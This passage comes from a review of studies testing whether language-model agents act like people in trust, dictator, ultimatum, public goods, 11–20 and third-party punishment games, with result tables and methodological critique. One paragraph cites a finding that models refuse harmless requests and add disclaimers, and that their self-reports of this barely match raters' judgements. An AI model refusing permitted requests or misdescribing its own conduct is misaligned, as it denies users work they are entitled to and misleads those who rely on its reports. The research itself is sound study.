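Mannekote and colleagues suggested that reasoning models might do better. The clearest newer evidence comes from outside the trust game. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked in three ways for the probability of an event and had the models make 13 decisions that depended on it, such as whether to test the patient.

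They then checked whether a single number, the model's inferred degree of belief, could predict all its answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering, the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. For the best of them, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted when the same problem was presented as a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models compared on this point, showed little of this shift.

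The poor results for Llama and Gemma may therefore be out of date. But Smolin and Wilder tested models acting on their own estimates of facts, with instructions that often spelled out the payoffs. A trust-game agent has to act as another person whose motives the prompt barely describes. A model's own choices can also differ from its predictions of what people do, as they do in whistleblowing cases.

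Their results are also a reason to ask about beliefs in the same conversation as the choice. In two of the models, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a given case depended on which chain of reasoning the model happened to write first. Mannekote and colleagues used separate prompts to collect beliefs about groups, whereas Xie and colleagues had each agent write its beliefs just before naming a sum.

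### What a model expects of a stranger

Besides holding beliefs about groups, a trustor has to guess how much a stranger will return. Yan and colleagues estimated this default expectation with iterated in-context learning, in which a model's guesses become the observations for its next guesses.

The prompt lists how much five earlier trustees received ($3, $9, $15, $21 and $27) and how much each returned. The model then predicts what share the next trustee will return. If it answers 0.6, a program simulates five new trustees who return each dollar with a probability of 0.6, and puts their returns into a new prompt. The researchers repeated this 30 times in each chain and ran 270 chains per model, starting from shares between 0.1 and 0.9.

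The chain drifts towards the model's own expectation because five exchanges are limited evidence. Suppose a reasoner's expectations follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. After seeing trustees return *Y* of the $75, its best estimate is

(α + *Y*)/(α + β + 75).

Yan and colleagues used human expectations with a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. For a reasoner with these expectations, α + β is about 17. Each estimate is 18% prior expectation and 82% evidence, so each step removes about 18% of the remaining distance to 0.372. A chain that started at 0.9 would on average reach 0.80 after one step, 0.44 after ten and 0.38 after twenty. The real chains typically settled within 20 steps.

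Yan and colleagues measured how far each model's distribution was from the human one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. GPT-4.1 was the closest of the 20 models, at 0.130. The distributions from Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each had two separate peaks, and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns than people give. Models that ranked higher for general ability were not significantly closer to the human distribution.

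The procedure estimates the centre of a model's expectations more reliably than their spread. It recovers the full distribution if each answer is a random draw from those expectations, but the model is prompted to give a single prediction. If a model had exactly the human expectations and always gave its best estimate, it would end with a standard deviation of about 0.08, not 0.114, and a divergence of roughly 0.12. GPT-4.1's divergence of 0.130 is only slightly worse than that.

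The prompt told the model to imagine it was a behavioural economist predicting other people, so these expectations might not guide its own play. To test whether they do, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 one earlier exchange and had it play as trustee. They predicted the share it would return by combining that exchange with one of three starting expectations. The predictions correlated with GPT-4.1's choices at 0.82 using its own elicited expectations, 0.82 using the human ones and 0.79 using a flat distribution that treats every share as equally likely. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore came from the earlier exchange. Using the elicited expectations instead of the human ones reduced the typical error slightly, from 0.127 to 0.119, and the researchers report this result only for GPT-4.1.

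Training can still shift expectations and transfers in the same direction. The copies that Kumar and colleagues trained on documents about helpful AI users sent more to strangers and expected more money back than the copies trained on documents about exploitative users. Even after ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid generously, the copies trained on exploitative users sent $7.3 to an ordinary person but only $3.7 to someone described as an AI-assistant user.

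### Questionnaires, persuasion and investments

Psychologists often measure trust by asking people about it. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared a questionnaire with two less direct measures in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers tried 24 ways of building trust between two copies of a model, such as a short friendly chat or an instruction describing a long collaboration. They then gave one copy an 18-item trust questionnaire, a set of investment games with budgets of up to $100,000, or an argument against an answer it would normally give. The argument was always the same, so if it persuaded the copy more, the relationship was the reason.

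Methods that raised scores on one part of the questionnaire tended to raise scores on the others, and there was similar agreement among the investment games and between the two persuasion tasks. But correlations between the three types of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. Combining a chat with a trusting instruction made the models easiest to persuade but did worst in the investment games. A friendly chat barely changed DeepSeek's questionnaire answers but made it much easier to persuade.

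Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring. GPT-4o already scored 79% in the low-stakes games before any attempt to build trust, so its score had little room to rise. The models were also dealing with copies of themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence about simulated people. Even so, someone who used the questionnaire to choose a trusting agent for an investment game could easily have picked the wrong one.

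Questions written for people might suit language models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but their answers barely correlated with 151 people's ratings of their actual replies (mean correlation 0.09). The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that raters judged most reliably, but 0.40 for wordiness.

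There is a related gap between models' economic preferences and their choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in every game and for every model tested, the model's choices earned more money than its separately elicited preferences predicted.

### Judging a person's character

In ordinary life, people usually know something about those they decide whether to trust. Lerman and Dover examined whether models' trust depends on competence, integrity and benevolence, three qualities that psychologists regard as the basis of trust. Their study, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026, compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions with those of about a thousand people. Both the models and the people favoured those described as capable, honest and kind.

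People tended to form one overall impression, so a person who seemed honest also seemed more competent. The models scored the three qualities more separately, so a researcher using them to study first impressions would miss much of this halo effect. The models also judged character and made decisions in the same session, where one answer can influence the next, so agreement between the judgements and decisions is weaker evidence than it would be across separate sessions.

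The study found that the models' decisions depended on more than a person's character. Age and gender affected them, and religion changed the outcome even when every other detail was the same, especially where money was involved. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that one model sometimes rewarded a trait that another penalised. A model's description of whom it considers honest or capable therefore leaves out some of the factors that affect its decisions about money.

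### What a gap means for a simulation

People's stated beliefs don't always match their choices either. Buyl and colleagues cite human studies with conflicting results on whether surveys and trust games measure the same thing, and Smolin and Wilder note that people's stated probabilities and choices often conflict. An agent standing in for people should reproduce this gap, so one whose answers and choices always agreed could be a poor substitute for a person who says most people can be trusted and then sends only $2. None of these studies measured the gap in both agents and people on the same trust task.

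A model's prediction is a quick first guess at the direction of an effect, but the results for education show that it needs checking with a small simulation. Predicted sizes are less useful. The dollar estimates greatly overstated the effects of personality and politics compared with the simulation, so a study planned from them would recruit too few participants.

The spreads that agents state can mislead in the same way. In the sample answer about political views, no group had a standard deviation above $2.50. The figures from Kovacs and colleagues, which include 28% of people sending everything and 5% sending nothing, imply a standard deviation of at least 2.7 on the same ten-point scale.

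An agent's forecast of its own choice would predict a person's behaviour only if the forecast matched the agent's later choice and that choice matched the person's. If the forecast correlated with the agent's choice at 0.8, the agent's choice correlated with the person's at 0.3, and the errors in the two steps were independent, the forecast would correlate with the person's behaviour at only 0.24.

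## Dictator, ultimatum and other money games

In the trust game, GPT-4 agents sent more than people did, and sent nearly as much when the other player could not repay them. If these are general tendencies of language models, they should also appear in games where the other player has no power or can reject an offer, and in games where success depends on guessing what the other player will do.

### A Turing test for choices

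*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) made the best-known early case that chatbots play like people. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each role in six games 30 times, and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students, on a platform for classroom experiments. The six games included the dictator and trust games, as well as the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. They also included the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more individually by defecting.

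For each role, the researchers drew one choice at random from the chatbot and one from the human records. Whichever choice was more common among people won. They repeated this 10,000 times. GPT-4 did better than a randomly drawn person in five of eight roles and on average across all eight, while GPT-3.5 did worse on average.

This test rewards typical choices, so a player that always makes the most common choice can outscore real people. Suppose that half of people give $50, 30% give nothing and 20% give $100. A machine that always gives $50 wins half of its comparisons and ties the other half, while a randomly drawn person wins 31% and loses 31%. The researchers acknowledge this. It matters here because GPT-4 offered exactly half every time, both as dictator and as proposer in the ultimatum game.

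Where the chatbots differed from people, they were usually more generous. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma in 91.7% of sessions, GPT-3.5 in 76.7% and people in 45.1%. Many people gave nothing as dictators, but neither chatbot ever did. As a trustor, GPT-4 also fell short of the human benchmark, because it usually sent about half while people tended towards the extremes.

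Mei and colleagues then asked what the players seemed to be maximising. They scored each outcome as

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff,

and looked for the *b* that best explained the choices. It was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. A player with a *b* of 0.5 cares only about the total, which makes every split in a dictator game equally good, so this formula cannot explain why GPT-4 always chose the even one. The researchers also tried a formula that does distinguish between splits, and it separated people more clearly from the chatbots, with people more selfish.

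### The 11–20 money request game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested eight models on a game about outguessing an opponent, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

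Asking for 20 is the obvious start. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and earn 39, and one who expects 19 should ask for 18 and earn 38. This reasoning continues down to 11, which nobody can undercut, so the best reply to 11 is 20 and the cycle repeats. Economists call the number of steps a player takes from 20 the level of reasoning, so 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1 and 17 is level 3.

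People typically chose 17. The more advanced models, except GPT-3.5, tended to choose 19 or 20, and GPT-4 answered 19 in all 1,000 runs. If GPT-4 played against copies of itself, no copy would earn the bonus, and each would do better by asking for 20.

Gao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of 108 people. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they have no answer in common.

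| Model | What it was given | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Rules | 0.490 |
| GPT-4 | Rules | 0.503 |
| GPT-3.5 | Rules | 0.417 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rules | 0.394 |
| Centaur | Rules, after training on other human experiments | 0.201 |
| GPT-4 | Rules and the original research paper | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o | Rules, after training on the human answers | 0.015 |

Judging from GPT-4's score, about 12% of people chose 19, so its answer was within the human range. Mei and colleagues could have counted that as a resemblance, but it captures almost none of the variation among people. Of the versions tested, only the trained GPT-4o was statistically indistinguishable from people. Gao and colleagues had trained it on a reconstruction of the same 108 answers, so its success doesn't show that it could predict a new group's answers.

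The models' answers also changed for reasons that should not matter. GPT-3.5's average request was 15.5 in English and 18.1 in German. Claude 3 Sonnet's average fell from 19.99 in April 2024 to 19.03 in October in the same game. Adding the age, income and other details of 143 real participants did not make the answers more varied. When Gao and colleagues changed the rules so that 20 also won the bonus against 11, people chose 19 more often, but the answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change.

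Gao and colleagues conclude that the models reason less deeply than people. An answer of 19 is weak evidence for this, since even a player capable of ten steps of reasoning should ask for 19 if it expects the other to ask for 20. The written explanations are stronger evidence, because both Claude models sometimes wrongly claimed that asking for one shekel more than the opponent would win the bonus. These models are from early 2024, and newer ones may understand the rules better but still not match people's spread of answers.

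### Offers that the other player can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this offers almost nothing. Human proposers usually offer 40–50% of the money, and responders often reject offers below 20%. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000, without giving them personas. The models either played for themselves or advised a person, and their opponent was either a person or another AI. The table averages over all these conditions.

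| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes. In "Spock" mode, a model offers as little as possible; in human mode, it offers roughly an even split; and in altruistic mode, it gives away more than half. The same model can switch between them. Llama 3.3 offered about 72 percentage points less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. Its average offer of 44% resembles a human average only because it combines very large offers with small ones, few of which resemble a typical human offer.

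The models' most common reason for generosity was the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, to make acceptance more likely. This is poor advice for someone who wants money, because an even split earns $5 if accepted and so beats a certain $1 on average unless its chance of acceptance is below 20%. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite produces such offers. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. It described the whole $10 as money "to distribute", then asked for the amounts to "keep" and to "distribute", so a model could have entered the whole sum under the second heading by mistake.

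Spock mode can also lose money against people. GPT-5 mini advised one person to offer another an average of about 3.5% of $10, citing the theory that a rational responder accepts any offer. Real responders often reject much larger offers, so a strategic proposer would offer more than the minimum.

Comparing models' ultimatum offers with their gifts in a dictator game makes it easier to see whether they respond to the threat of rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison for ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. People usually offer more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. Five models did the same: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more as dictators. Most of the newer models therefore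 matched the human pattern.

Polachek and colleagues took their stakes and instructions from a 2011 experiment in north-east India by Steffen Andersen and colleagues. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Human proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, steadily lowered its offers, which averaged 2%, compared with 19% for people. Giving proposers 493 rupees beforehand lowered offers in nine of the ten models, although wealth had no significant effect on people.

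The human average of 19% is low for an ultimatum game, probably in part because the instructions explained that the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most if the responder cared only about money. Given the same explanation, GPT-5.1 offered 45%, which is within the 40–50% people usually offer in ultimatum games but more than twice the human average here. Araujo and Uhlig found far lower offers from GPT-5 mini, a related model, but they used a different prompt that did not ask it to act as a person.

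Polachek and colleagues also tested whether repeating an instruction to respond as a human would make models behave more like people. Their prompts opened with the instruction, and one version repeated it at the end. For most models, the repetition raised offers, often moving them further from the human average.

### Reasoning step by step lowers cooperation

Much of the early evidence for generosity comes from models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning affects generosity, starting with GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players decides whether to contribute their money to a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If a player contributes $100, each of the four receives $50, so the group gains $100 overall but the contributor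 loses $50.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it used 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also cut cooperation by 57.7%. The content of the steps may matter as much as their number. In one published example, the model's plan ended with a step to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which favours keeping the money.

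Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies in three cooperation games and three punishment games. In second-party punishment, a player can pay to penalise someone who failed to cooperate with them. In third-party punishment, an outsider can pay to penalise someone who treated another player badly. They also counted refusing a low ultimatum offer as punishment, because it costs the responder money.

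| Game and measure | GPT-4o | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share given | 49.6% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 95% | 16% | 96% | 3% |
| Public goods: contributed | 96% | 20% | 100% | 2% |
| Ultimatum: lowest share accepted | 10.0% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Second-party: punished | 13% | 4% | 100% | 74% |
| Third-party: punished | 98% | 59% | 100% | 81% |

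Reasoning made the OpenAI and Google models less willing to pay to help or punish others, although the difference between GPT-4o and o1 in the ultimatum game could be due to chance (p = 0.083). GPT-4o almost always paid to punish on someone else's behalf but rarely did so when it was the victim.

DeepSeek's models partly break the pattern. The reasoning model R1 gave less as dictator than the ordinary V3 (27.6% against 48.8%) and never cooperated in the other two cooperation games. But V3 had cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas, so there the rate could hardly fall further. R1 also punished less than V3 when it was the victim and more when it was an outsider. In the dictator game of Polachek and colleagues, which includes a reminder that giving the minimum earns the most, R1 almost always gave nothing.

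Selfish reasoning reduced group earnings. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 runs for each mixture of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

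The title of Li and Shirado's paper refers to a finding that people who decide quickly cooperate more than those who deliberate, though researchers still debate how to interpret it. Li and Shirado tested no people, so they can show that the models differ in the same direction, but not which model is closer to people. In data from Mei and colleagues, the human cooperation rate was 45%, between GPT-4o's 95% and o1's 16%. The two studies used different rules and the human sample was mostly students, but neither model looks like a good substitute for an average player.

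### Two explanations of the differences

Teo proposes that a model recognises the type of game, recalls a level of reasoning associated with it, and keeps to that level however the game develops. This would explain why GPT-4 always answered 19 in the money request game. Repeated runs of one model mostly take the same number of reasoning steps, whereas people vary in how many they take.

Teo tested whether play changes over ten rounds of a public goods game with models from the Qwen 2.5 family. People start by contributing about half their money, then contribute 0.91 tokens less each round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. When asked directly, the largest model responded to others much as people do, contributing about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each token the others gave. It also contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But it almost never contributed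 less when told that a round was the last, even though cooperation could no longer bring future rewards.

A model that contributed less when its partners did, or when it knew the round was the last, would count against this account. Some larger models do behave this way. GPT-4o reduced its contributions when grouped with o1, and Teo, who limits his conclusion to the model sizes he tested, cites a 2026 benchmark in which frontier models defected in the last round. In an experiment by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 also switched to defection whenever its partner defected first, but it could have been recalling the famous tit-for-tat rule rather than revising its expectations. A repeated game unfamiliar to the model would better distinguish these explanations.

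The reasoning-depth account also needs an independent way to identify a model's starting point. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, Teo starts from 50 and gets levels at 33.3 and 22.2. The largest Qwen model's constant answer of 44.44 is not one of these levels, but it is two steps from 100. If researchers can choose the starting point after seeing the answer, they can fit a level to almost any number. Reasoning depth also doesn't explain generosity in the dictator game, where there is no opponent's choice to anticipate.

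The other explanation concerns what models leave out. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, writes human play as

human choice = textbook choice + δ,

where δ is the systematic deviation that comes from people's limited ability to calculate. He argues that a model has read the textbook solutions to famous games and can recall them, so its δ should be close to zero. In the ultimatum game, the textbook responder accepts one cent and the human deviation is the refusal of unfair offers. GPT-5 mini, which accepted almost any offer, fits well.

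GPT-4's even splits do not fit the claim that δ is near zero in such games. The textbook dictator gives nothing, so a model that gives half without being asked to imitate people deviates from the textbook more than most people do. GPT-4o's high cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also further from the textbook than most people's play. Teo's own survey of the literature contradicts the claim too, since it lists several models as fairer and more cooperative than people.

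A weaker version of the claim, that models deviate from the textbook solution but not in the way people do, could still hold. Teo says a human-like deviation should depend on circumstances such as the stakes and the opponent's identity, lean in a predictable direction, depend on earlier rounds, and stay stable when researchers reword the game. He would give up the claim if a model showed all four features in a well-known game without any prompt to act human, or if a model's deviations looked human in a new game whose solution it could not have read. Wording strongly affects models' choices in trust games, which supports the weaker version, but none of these studies applied all four tests to the same model.

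### Compromising over risk

Most of these games offer a few fixed choices, which makes gradual adjustment hard to see. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players forage for rewards near a predator. Each player chooses one of nine positions, and bolder positions earn more but carry a greater risk of attack. Players spend 120 rounds alone and then 60 rounds in pairs. Each pair forages at the midpoint of its two choices and shares the gains and losses equally.

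The study compared 764 people with 800 agents built on the older Llama 3.3 70B. The agents had cautious, neutral or bold personas. In both groups, partners' choices became more similar on average when they played together, which suggests that agents compromise as people do.

The round-by-round choices, however, differed between people and agents. People moved more when they were further from their partner (coefficient −0.371), and this effect was weaker in agents (−0.076). People also responded when their partner had just moved towards them (−0.147), while agents showed no detectable response (−0.016, standard error 0.010). The bolder partner conceded more among people, but the more cautious partner did among agents. The agents might have been useful for studying where pairs end up, but they would have misled a researcher studying how people negotiate.

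Agents also assigned credit and blame differently from people. After each round, players divided the credit for a reward or the blame for an attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, and agents claimed 0.031 more. Both took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. This tendency was stronger after failures for people and after successes for agents. People who gave more weight to their partner's payoff were less self-serving about credit and blame, but in agents this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the distance between partners.

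### Telling the agent who its partner is

The partner's identity can change an agent's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. In the trust games of Xie and colleagues, most models sent more to a human than to another language model. In the ultimatum games of Araujo and Uhlig, the effect varied more by model. After controlling for the stakes and for whether the model was advising a person, a human responder raised offers by 27 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13 for the smaller Llama, and 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. It lowered Gemma's offers by 24 points and made no clear difference to the larger Llama's. These effects also changed with the stakes, so a correction estimated at $10 might not work at $10,000.

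Telling a model that it is playing against itself can also change how much it contributes to a common fund. In *The AI in the Mirror*, contributions differed significantly between this instruction and one that described the opponents as other AI agents.

People, too, treat artificial partners differently. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when a language model took over their partner's decisions. A 2025 study by Barak and Costa-Gomes, cited by Teo, found that people guessed significantly lower numbers in the two-thirds game against language models than against people, which is consistent with expecting more calculating opponents.

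Some change in response to an artificial partner is therefore human-like, but to stand in for people, agents have to change in the same direction and by a similar amount. Most human baselines come from games in which people knew they were playing other people. If an agent knows it is playing another AI, a gap between its offer and the human average could come from the partner's label rather than from the model being a poor stand-in for a person.

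## Paying to punish unfairness as an outside observer

A responder who rejects a low ultimatum offer may be retaliating against the person who made it. In third-party punishment, the person who pays to punish has lost nothing and gains nothing, so the payment shows how much they care about how strangers treat each other. Li and Shirado tested only models in this game, but three other projects compared agents directly with people, and most of the models in those projects punished more readily than people did.

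### The rules and the human results

Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher designed the standard version of the game in 2004. A divider has 100 points and gives a receiver, who has none, anything from 0 to 50. An observer with 50 points can then spend points to punish the divider, who loses three for each one spent. The players are anonymous and play only once, so the observer can't earn a good reputation or teach the divider to behave better next time.

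At every split that gave the receiver less than half, about 60% of the 22 observers punished the divider. Dividers who gave nothing lost 42 points on average. Each 10 points withheld led to an average deduction of 8.4, so withholding points still left dividers slightly better off. In a separate experiment, receivers who could punish their own divider punished about twice as harshly as outside observers.

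The studies of language models use a simpler game with an all-or-nothing penalty. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gave one version to both people and agents. The divider splits 30 points, and an observer with 10 points either accepts the split or pays a stated cost to wipe out everything the divider kept. If the divider keeps 16 and gives 14, and punishment costs 6, an observer who punishes is left with 4 points and the divider with none.

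| Observer's choice | Divider | Receiver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Punish | 0 | 14 | 4 |

A selfish observer accepts the split and keeps the 10 points. An observer who strictly follows the rule "punish every unequal split" pays the 6 points, and would still pay if the price were 9. A typical person would probably accept, because the split is nearly equal and the price is more than half of the observer's points. Punishing gives the receiver nothing and widens the gap between the two players from 2 points to 14, so an observer would have to want to penalise the divider's act, not just want equal outcomes, to have a reason to pay.

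People in this experiment weighed the unfairness of a split against the cost of punishing it. Liu and colleagues' coefficients imply that each point taken from the receiver multiplied a person's odds of punishing by about 1.8, and each extra point of cost cut those odds by about a quarter. A person would be about as likely to pay 6 points to punish an 18–12 split as to pay 2 points to punish a 16–14 split.

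Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the 6 points came to less than one US cent. The dividers and receivers were simulated. People still responded to the cost of punishing, but they might have punished less with more money at stake.

### How four models compared with people

Liu and colleagues tested two ordinary models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the main study, 1,017 people each played 60 trials, combining six splits, from 15–15 to 20–10, with ten costs, from 0 to 9. For each participant, the researchers created one agent per model, 4,068 in all, with a persona containing the participant's age, gender and scores on five questionnaires, including measures of sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity. A follow-up study with 142 more people brought the totals to 1,159 people and 796,100 decisions.

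People and agents also reported their emotions after seeing the split and again after choosing. They rated how pleasant the emotion was (valence) and how intense it was (arousal), each on a scale from −100 to 100.

The agents punished far more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person punished in 35% of trials, odds 12 times as high would mean a rate of about 86%.

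People also punished more with each step away from equality, whereas the agents' punishment jumped between 15–15 and 16–14, then stayed high and roughly level up to 20–10. Most agents responded less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. The worked trial is therefore good for telling agents from people, because a nearly equal split and a high cost discourage most people from punishing but not an agent that treats any inequality as a violation.

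Agents also reported stronger emotions than people did. After unequal splits, their valence scores were between 19 points (DeepSeek-V3) and 48 points (DeepSeek-R1) lower than people's. GPT-3.5 also gave much more negative scores than people after equal splits. The other three models, like people, gave higher valence scores after punishing than after accepting, but the difference was larger for the models.

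To see which of four inputs best predicted the choices, the researchers trained a classifier on the split, the cost and the two emotion scores given before the choice. They then used SHAP, a standard method, to measure how much each input contributed to each prediction. In the table, a positive weight means that stronger emotion or a higher cost went with more punishment. A negative correlation means that more unpleasant emotion went with more punishment.

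| | Correlation of valence with punishment | Weight of emotion | Weight of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.189 | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.567 | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.556 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.444 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.079 | +0.142 |

Another calculation gave each input's share of the total influence, ignoring direction. In people, fairness (34%), cost (31%) and the two emotion scores combined (35%) had almost equal shares. Valence alone accounted for 43% in o3-mini and 41% in DeepSeek-R1. Fairness had the largest share in GPT-3.5 (54%) and DeepSeek-V3 (37%). Cost had a smaller share in every model than in people.

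These shares do not cleanly separate emotion from fairness. If an agent's valence score falls by a fixed amount with each step away from equality, the score and the split carry the same information, and the classifier can assign the weight to either one. People's reports are noisier, so more of the weight goes to the split. Emotion may have a high weight in the reasoning models partly because their scores follow the split closely.

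The effect of cost is easier to interpret because the experimenters set it independently of the split. The reasoning models responded to cost more like people than the ordinary models did, and o3-mini was the closest of the four on a combined measure of emotion and cost. But the classifier correctly predicted between 88% and 99% of the models' choices, compared with 77% of people's, so the agents lacked much of the variation found among people.

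Liu and colleagues compare the differences between models to child development, in which children first react in all-or-nothing ways and later learn to weigh costs. Four models are too few to show that models develop this way, and the order of their release doesn't fit the comparison. o3-mini, which behaved most like people, came out in January 2025, before the versions of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 used in the study.

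### Whether emotion causes the punishment

Liu and colleagues tested whether emotion affects the agents' choices by running the same trials without asking for emotion reports. Agents punished more when asked to report their emotions. The reported coefficients imply that the request roughly doubled the odds of punishing in people and in o3-mini, and multiplied them by about 5 in DeepSeek-R1, 11 in DeepSeek-V3 and 170 in GPT-3.5. The researchers call this the first causal evidence that models use emotion to guide moral decisions.

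The experiment shows that the request changes the agent's choice, but that could happen without any emotion-like state. When the agent writes a valence of −60, it adds a negative reaction to the split to the text on which it then bases its choice. The request may also draw the agent's attention to the unfairness and away from the price of punishing. Asking the agent to rate how unfair the split was might raise punishment just as much.

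The differences between models also fit poorly with the emotional explanation. If the request worked by bringing out an emotion that guides the choice, it should matter most in models whose choices closely follow their reported emotions. The models fell in exactly the reverse order. GPT-3.5 had the weakest correlation between emotion and punishment and by far the largest response to the request, while o3-mini had the strongest correlation and the smallest response. Perhaps a reasoning model already evaluates the split before answering, so prompting it to do so adds little.

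As a control, 66 people solved two simple sums and marked the answers on an identical grid instead of reporting an emotion. They punished no more than before, so merely using the grid does not explain the effect in people.

The paper does not make clear whether the agents received the arithmetic control. A figure caption describes an arithmetic version of their prompt, but the paper gives arithmetic results only for people. The total of 796,100 decisions equals the people's trials plus three complete runs of all the agents, while comparing agents with and without emotion reports requires only two. The extra run could be the arithmetic task or a repeat of an earlier condition. Even if it was the arithmetic task, this control could not separate the effect of emotion from that of attention, because doing sums does not draw attention to unfairness.

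The human data also have weaknesses. The comparison between the emotion and arithmetic groups treats 1,420 decisions by 142 people as if they were independent, which overstates its precision. A comparison of the same people's choices before and during the emotion reports avoids this problem and still shows an increase (p = 0.013). But these people saw splits that gave the receiver only 10% to 23% of the money, while the unequal splits shown to agents gave the receiver 33% to 47%, so the sizes of the effects in people and agents are not comparable.

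The agents may still be following patterns inherited from training text, although Liu and colleagues also argue that the experiment rules this out. Stories in which an angry person retaliates are common, and a model could learn from them to follow an angry report with a punishment. A more direct test would be to edit the valence score before the agent chooses and see whether punishment falls, as with the reasons that agents write in trust games.

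### Other models, from almost no punishment to almost always

Two other projects used nearly the same game, but they are not fully independent checks because psychologist Zhen Wu of Tsinghua University is an author of all three. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 people with five models. Its simulation system, ProSim, based its 104 personas on Chinese population statistics and published personality norms, not on the participants.

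Of the five models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 hardly punished at all and responded to neither unfairness nor cost. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unequal split and largely ignored the price, as it did in *Outraged AI*. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 punished often but distinguished less between splits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were closest to people on average, though they punished very unequal splits more often than people did. The paper's general conclusion that agents respond to both unfairness and cost fits some of its models but not Qwen.

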